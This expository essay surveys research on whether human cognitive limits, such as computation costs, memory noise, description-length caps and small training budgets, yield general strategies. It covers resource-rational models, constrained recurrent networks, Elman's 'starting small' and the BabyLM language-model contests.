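Chen's argument about the brain's energy budget is one version of the common idea that people are proof that tight limits can produce general strategies. People learn from little experience and can't add processing power when a problem gets hard, yet they cope with a wide variety of tasks. Some psychologists connect these facts through resource rationality, the view that human strategies make good use of limited time, memory and computation, even when the answers aren't the best possible. In 2020, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned this view into a research method, in which researchers work out the best strategy for a mind with certain limits and then check whether people use it.

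Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, borrows a formula from computer science for deciding how much to think. A reasoner should choose the computation that maximises this difference:

expected value of the resulting action − cost of the computation

Suppose a rule of thumb gives the right option 80% of the time and takes 1 point of effort, while a careful calculation gives it 95% of the time and takes 4. Each method's score is its expected reward minus its effort. If the right option is worth 10 points, the rule of thumb scores 7 and the calculation 5.5. If it is worth 100, the rule of thumb scores 79 and the calculation 91. Length penalties for reasoning models have the same form, with tokens in place of effort.

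Griffiths uses the Rubik's cube to illustrate the effect of limits. Any scrambled cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but the shortest solutions have little structure, and Griffiths describes them as a gigantic lookup table. A complete table would take about 22 exabytes, so real programs combine smaller tables with search. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and work through subgoals. Their method takes more moves but is far shorter to describe, since it fits in a booklet. People can also reuse much of it on larger cubes, for which the table would be useless.

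### Human-like or general

Griffiths notes that psychologists tend to see people as error-prone, while computer scientists admire how many kinds of problem they can solve, and attributes both the errors and the versatility to limited computation. A network with human limits could therefore become more human-like just by making the same mistakes. An experiment that measures how well a network matches people's choices may not test whether it gives right answers on unfamiliar inputs.

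People are also a poor example of learning from scratch on a small budget. The text used to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model, would take over 5,000 years to read aloud, far longer than anyone lives. But Griffiths compares evolution to pretraining, because evolution prepared the brain to learn certain things quickly. People also get knowledge from teachers and books that no one could gather alone. They resemble the ARC contest entries that ran on a small budget but relied on training that someone else had already done.

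Griffiths expects machines to need human-like methods only when they face human-like limits, as a space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth might. A system with enough computation, for example, doesn't need subgoals because it can plan all the way to the end.

### Simplified plans

People also seem to simplify a problem before they start planning. A driver about to overtake has to think about oncoming cars but can ignore parked ones. Mark Ho and colleagues call this value-guided construal. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes it as a trade-off, in which the value of a simplified picture is how well the plan based on it works in the real situation, minus a penalty for the details the picture includes.

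Suppose keeping each obstacle in mind while crossing a maze takes as much effort as walking two steps. Keeping a wall in mind is then worthwhile if ignoring it would lead to a ten-step detour, but not if the best route never goes near it. Ho and colleagues used a model of this kind in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) to predict which obstacles people would notice and later remember, and the results supported their preregistered predictions.

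This differs from having a small model because people choose a new simplification for each maze, and an obstacle they ignore in one may matter in the next. They also need to know what to leave out without first working through the whole problem. Ho and colleagues leave open how people acquire that skill.

Ramadan, Tang and colleagues (2025) built suspected human limits into artificial networks in *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing*. The task was to follow an invisible ball through an H-shaped maze. The ball turned left or right, then up or down, and clicks marked when it entered each arm and reached the exit. People had to work out the exit from the two intervals between the clicks.

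The best method for the maze task is to compare both intervals with all four routes at once. The choices of 47 people better fitted a method that picks left or right from the first interval and up or down from the second, but reconsiders the other side if neither vertical arm fits well. Follow-up tests suggested two reasons. People did badly when they had to track four balls at once, and their judgements became less precise when they heard the clicks before seeing the maze.

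The researchers then trained networks with 128 recurrent units on the same task, using six combinations of three constraints:

- **A bottleneck** made the network commit to one side of the maze and attend mainly to the arms on that side.
- **Memory noise** blurred the intervals whenever the network went back to reconsider.
- **A different training target** rewarded the exit that best matched the network's own noisy measurements, instead of the true exit.

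Networks without the bottleneck behaved much like the best method, while those with all three constraints behaved most like people. The amount of memory noise determined which strategy these fully constrained networks used. They matched the best method with very little noise, reconsidered as people do with moderate noise, and rarely reconsidered with a lot of noise.

The designers partly built in this result, since the bottleneck more or less forces a network to decide one step at a time. The experiment shows that these constraints are enough to produce the human pattern, but not that they produce it in people, because other limits might lead to the same choices. Ramadan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't vary a person's mental capacity to test this. The result is, if anything, discouraging for the wider question of whether constraints produce more general strategies. The constraints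 moved the networks away from the best method for this task, and nobody tested whether they helped with other tasks.

### Learners with a limited description length

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, limited description length directly. They studied two-armed bandits, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. Each time the player picks the machine that looks better, they give up a chance to learn more about the other one.

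Training had two levels. An outer process adjusted the weights of a recurrent network over many bandit problems to maximise its total winnings. The weights then stayed fixed, and the network learned about each new pair of machines only through its memory of past choices and payouts. The outer process solved this problem:

maximise expected total reward, subject to KL(q‖p) ≤ C

Here p is a default probability distribution for the weights and q is the distribution training produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the information needed to specify weights from q to someone who knows only p. CompressARC penalizes its random numbers in a similar way. Binz and Schulz varied the limit C from 1 to 10,000 nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits.

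The limit changed how the networks explored. Below 100 nats, they only weakly favored the machine with the higher estimated payout, and their choices were noisy. Above that, they increasingly behaved as if they used Thompson sampling, which randomly draws a plausible payout for each machine based on the results so far and picks the machine with the higher draw. From about 1,000 nats, they also gave a small bonus to the machine whose payout was more uncertain.

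Binz and Schulz compared the networks with 44 people who had each played 20 bandit problems of ten choices. They scored each model with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises poor predictions and adjustable parameters, so lower is better. The networks scored 5,563, while the best earlier model, a mixture of known exploration strategies, scored 6,159. The networks were the best model for 32 of the 44 people. The gain per choice was small. Averaged over all 8,800 choices, the scores correspond to giving the option a person actually chose a probability of about 73% for the networks and about 70% for the mixture.

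Researchers tested whether changing the limit had the right effects by comparing the learners with people whose mental resources plausibly differ. One comparison used the Iowa Gambling Task. A player makes 100 choices among four options. Two options always give 100 points but carry occasional penalties that average 125 points per turn, so the player loses an average of 25 points per turn. The other two give 50 points, with penalties that average 25, so the player gains an average of 25. Healthy people gradually move to the safer options. In a 1994 study, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, kept choosing the risky ones.

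Networks with a high limit chose mostly the safe options, and those with a low enough limit chose mostly the risky ones. Binz and Schulz explain that the regular payment is easy to estimate and the irregular penalty is hard, so a learner with few bits available bases its choices on the payment and ignores the penalty. The tight limit produced a heuristic that works when penalties are small and does worse than random choice when they aren't.

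The other comparison used data from 147 people aged 12 to 28. They saw four results from a pair of machines and then had either one or six free choices. Exploring is more worthwhile with six, because there is time to use what it reveals. Deliberate exploration here means choosing the machine seen less often, and older participants were better at saving it for the longer games. Random exploration also rose in the longer games, but by the same amount at every age. The networks showed both patterns as their description length increased, although the effect on deliberate exploration was about half as large as the effect of age. Training the networks for noisier payouts narrowed this gap but did not close it.

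These matches are more informative than a single good fit because adjusting one limit reproduced differences between groups of people. But brain damage has effects other than reducing the number of bits in a learning rule, and teenagers gain experience as well as capacity. In both comparisons, a looser limit also went with more capable behaviour.

Binz and Schulz nevertheless end by suggesting that favoring short descriptions could lead to more generally capable machines, because a rule that fits in a few bits might apply across many domains. Their experiments don't test this, since they studied each network on problems like those it was trained on. They also note that people face other limits, such as computing time and short-term memory, which their model leaves out.

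### Tiny networks as models of choice

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained small networks to predict the choices of individual animals and people rather than to win rewards. In one task, a monkey chose between two options. One gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, until the odds switched without warning.

Networks with one to four units predicted animals' choices as well as larger networks did, and better than over 30 standard psychological models. They also beat models of an ideal reasoner that knows how the task works, which means the animals weren't making the best possible choices. For people, who did more complicated tasks, networks with 5 to 20 units predicted choices best.

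So few units may be enough because the tasks are simple, often with only two options, and not necessarily because brains use very simple strategies. Ji-An and colleagues say that they expected few units to be enough. The networks are also less constrained than the unit count suggests. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, while the psychological models have 2 to 10. Because of this flexibility, the networks needed 500 to 3,000 choices from one animal before they did better than the standard models. Distilling each tiny network from a large one trained on many animals cut this to 350 choices in one task.

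The networks' small size made them easier to interpret. With a one-unit network, the researchers could plot how every outcome changed a monkey's preference. With a two-unit network, they found that when an option gave no reward, its estimated value drifted toward the value of the other option, not toward zero as standard models assume. Adding this drift to a standard model improved its predictions.

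They also trained a network to earn as much reward as possible on one of the tasks. Its strategy was close to the ideal reasoner's and differed from the strategies animals used on the same task. So a network can do a task well without behaving like an animal. The tiny networks behaved like animals because they copied the animals' choices, which weren't ideal.

### Starting small

Another possibility is that limits help early in learning and should then loosen. Jeffrey Elman made the best-known case for this in 1993, with a recurrent network that learned to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. Some sentences contained relative clauses, such as "boys who the dog chases run", where "run" has to agree with "boys" several words earlier.

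Elman's network failed to learn the grammar when it had its full memory and the full mixture of sentences from the start. It succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. It also succeeded with the full mixture when he wiped its memory every few words at first and slowly lengthened the interval. The proposed explanation is that a short memory hides the long, confusing dependencies until the network has learned the short ones.

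The psychologist Elissa Newport had made a parallel claim about children in 1990, under the name "less is more". Children can hold only small pieces of speech in mind, and Newport argued that this helps them find the parts that make up language. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) summarises evidence for this. Adults learned artificial languages better when they began with simplified input. Children who heard a speaker use a form inconsistently tended to turn it into a regular rule, but adults did not. The children's version is more systematic but less faithful to what they heard, so whether it counts as better learning depends on whether the inconsistency was an error.

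Douglas Rohde and David Plaut couldn't reproduce the advantage Elman found in starting small, as they reported in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (1997) and, at greater length, in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999). Their networks learned similar languages from the full mixture of sentences, with no early limit on memory. When they made the languages more like English by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs, starting small made learning worse. With these restrictions, earlier words give clues about words much later in the sentence, and a network with a short memory can't use those clues.

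Researchers have since returned to the idea with transformers. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) tested a memory that fades with distance, at about the scale of human working memory, and stays the same throughout training. This limit helped the model learn language but made it worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, which is a common test of whether a model processes language as people do.

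### The BabyLM contests

Since 2023, entrants in the yearly BabyLM contest have trained language models on about as many words as a child hears. They can use up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many.

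Many entrants have tried a curriculum, which presents easy material before hard material, as in the first of Elman's two methods. In the first contest, most of these attempts failed or helped only a little. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that curricula were still the most popular approach in 2025, but that the best entries instead changed the model's design or its training objective.

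Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that curricula ordered by criteria people chose in advance, such as sentence length or grammatical complexity, haven't given consistent gains. Ordering text by how the model itself responds to each piece has made a substantial difference, but this may have no counterpart in a child's experience.

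Starting with short stretches of text has a better record. It is closer to Elman's second method, because a model can't use words from outside the stretch it is reading. In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), the winner on language understanding trained on sequences of at most 32 tokens, then 64, then 128, and finally on the full text, which raised its average score from 59.70 to 60.99. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model that trained first on separate lines and then on whole documents. It gained 8.5 points on one grammar test and lost a little on another. Neither result rules out other benefits of short sequences, because neither was compared with the reverse schedule.

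The 2025 contest also scored models on how human-like they were. Some tests measured whether a model's word probabilities predicted people's reading times, whether it inflected invented words as people do, and whether it learned words in roughly the same order as children do. The table gives some results for models trained on 10 million words.

| Model | Human-likeness | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|
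| MoEP (winner on human-likeness) | 31.5 | 53.2 |
| AMLM-Hard | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| GPT-2 (baseline) | 19.8 | 49.1 |
| GPT-BERT, mixed training (baseline) | 13.4 | 57.3 |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay (winner on language tasks) | 8.4 | 58.3 |

The winner on language tasks had one of the lowest human-likeness scores. Charpentier and colleagues found that the two scores tended to rise together in the other divisions but not in this division. The two AMLM models, variants of one method, had almost the same task score but very different human-likeness scores. This suggests the human-likeness score is sensitive to details of training, so it is weak evidence that a model learns as a child does.

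Children are also limited in more than the amount of text they get. Early contests let models reread their text any number of times, and in 2024 the entries that used more compute tended to score higher. Since 2025, models may read at most a billion words in the main division and 100 million in the smaller one, counting repeats. Under that cap, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between compute and scores in either division. Bazin and colleagues point out that a child still doesn't get ten passes through the same text. The training text also isn't always much like what a child hears. Only about 10% of the 2024 winner's training data was speech to children, and the 2025 winner on language tasks in the smaller division used none.

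The contests show that a model can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. Some of the 2025 entries came close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. On a broader set of language-understanding tasks, the entries scored below both Llama and people.

In one test, models had to give the past tense of made-up verbs such as "veed", which they can't have memorised. Scores were flat for roughly the first 10 to 50 million words of training and then began to rise. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that this could be a shift from memorisation to generalisation, but nobody has examined the models' internal activity to check. If the contest had capped training at 10 million words, it would have ended before the scores improved.
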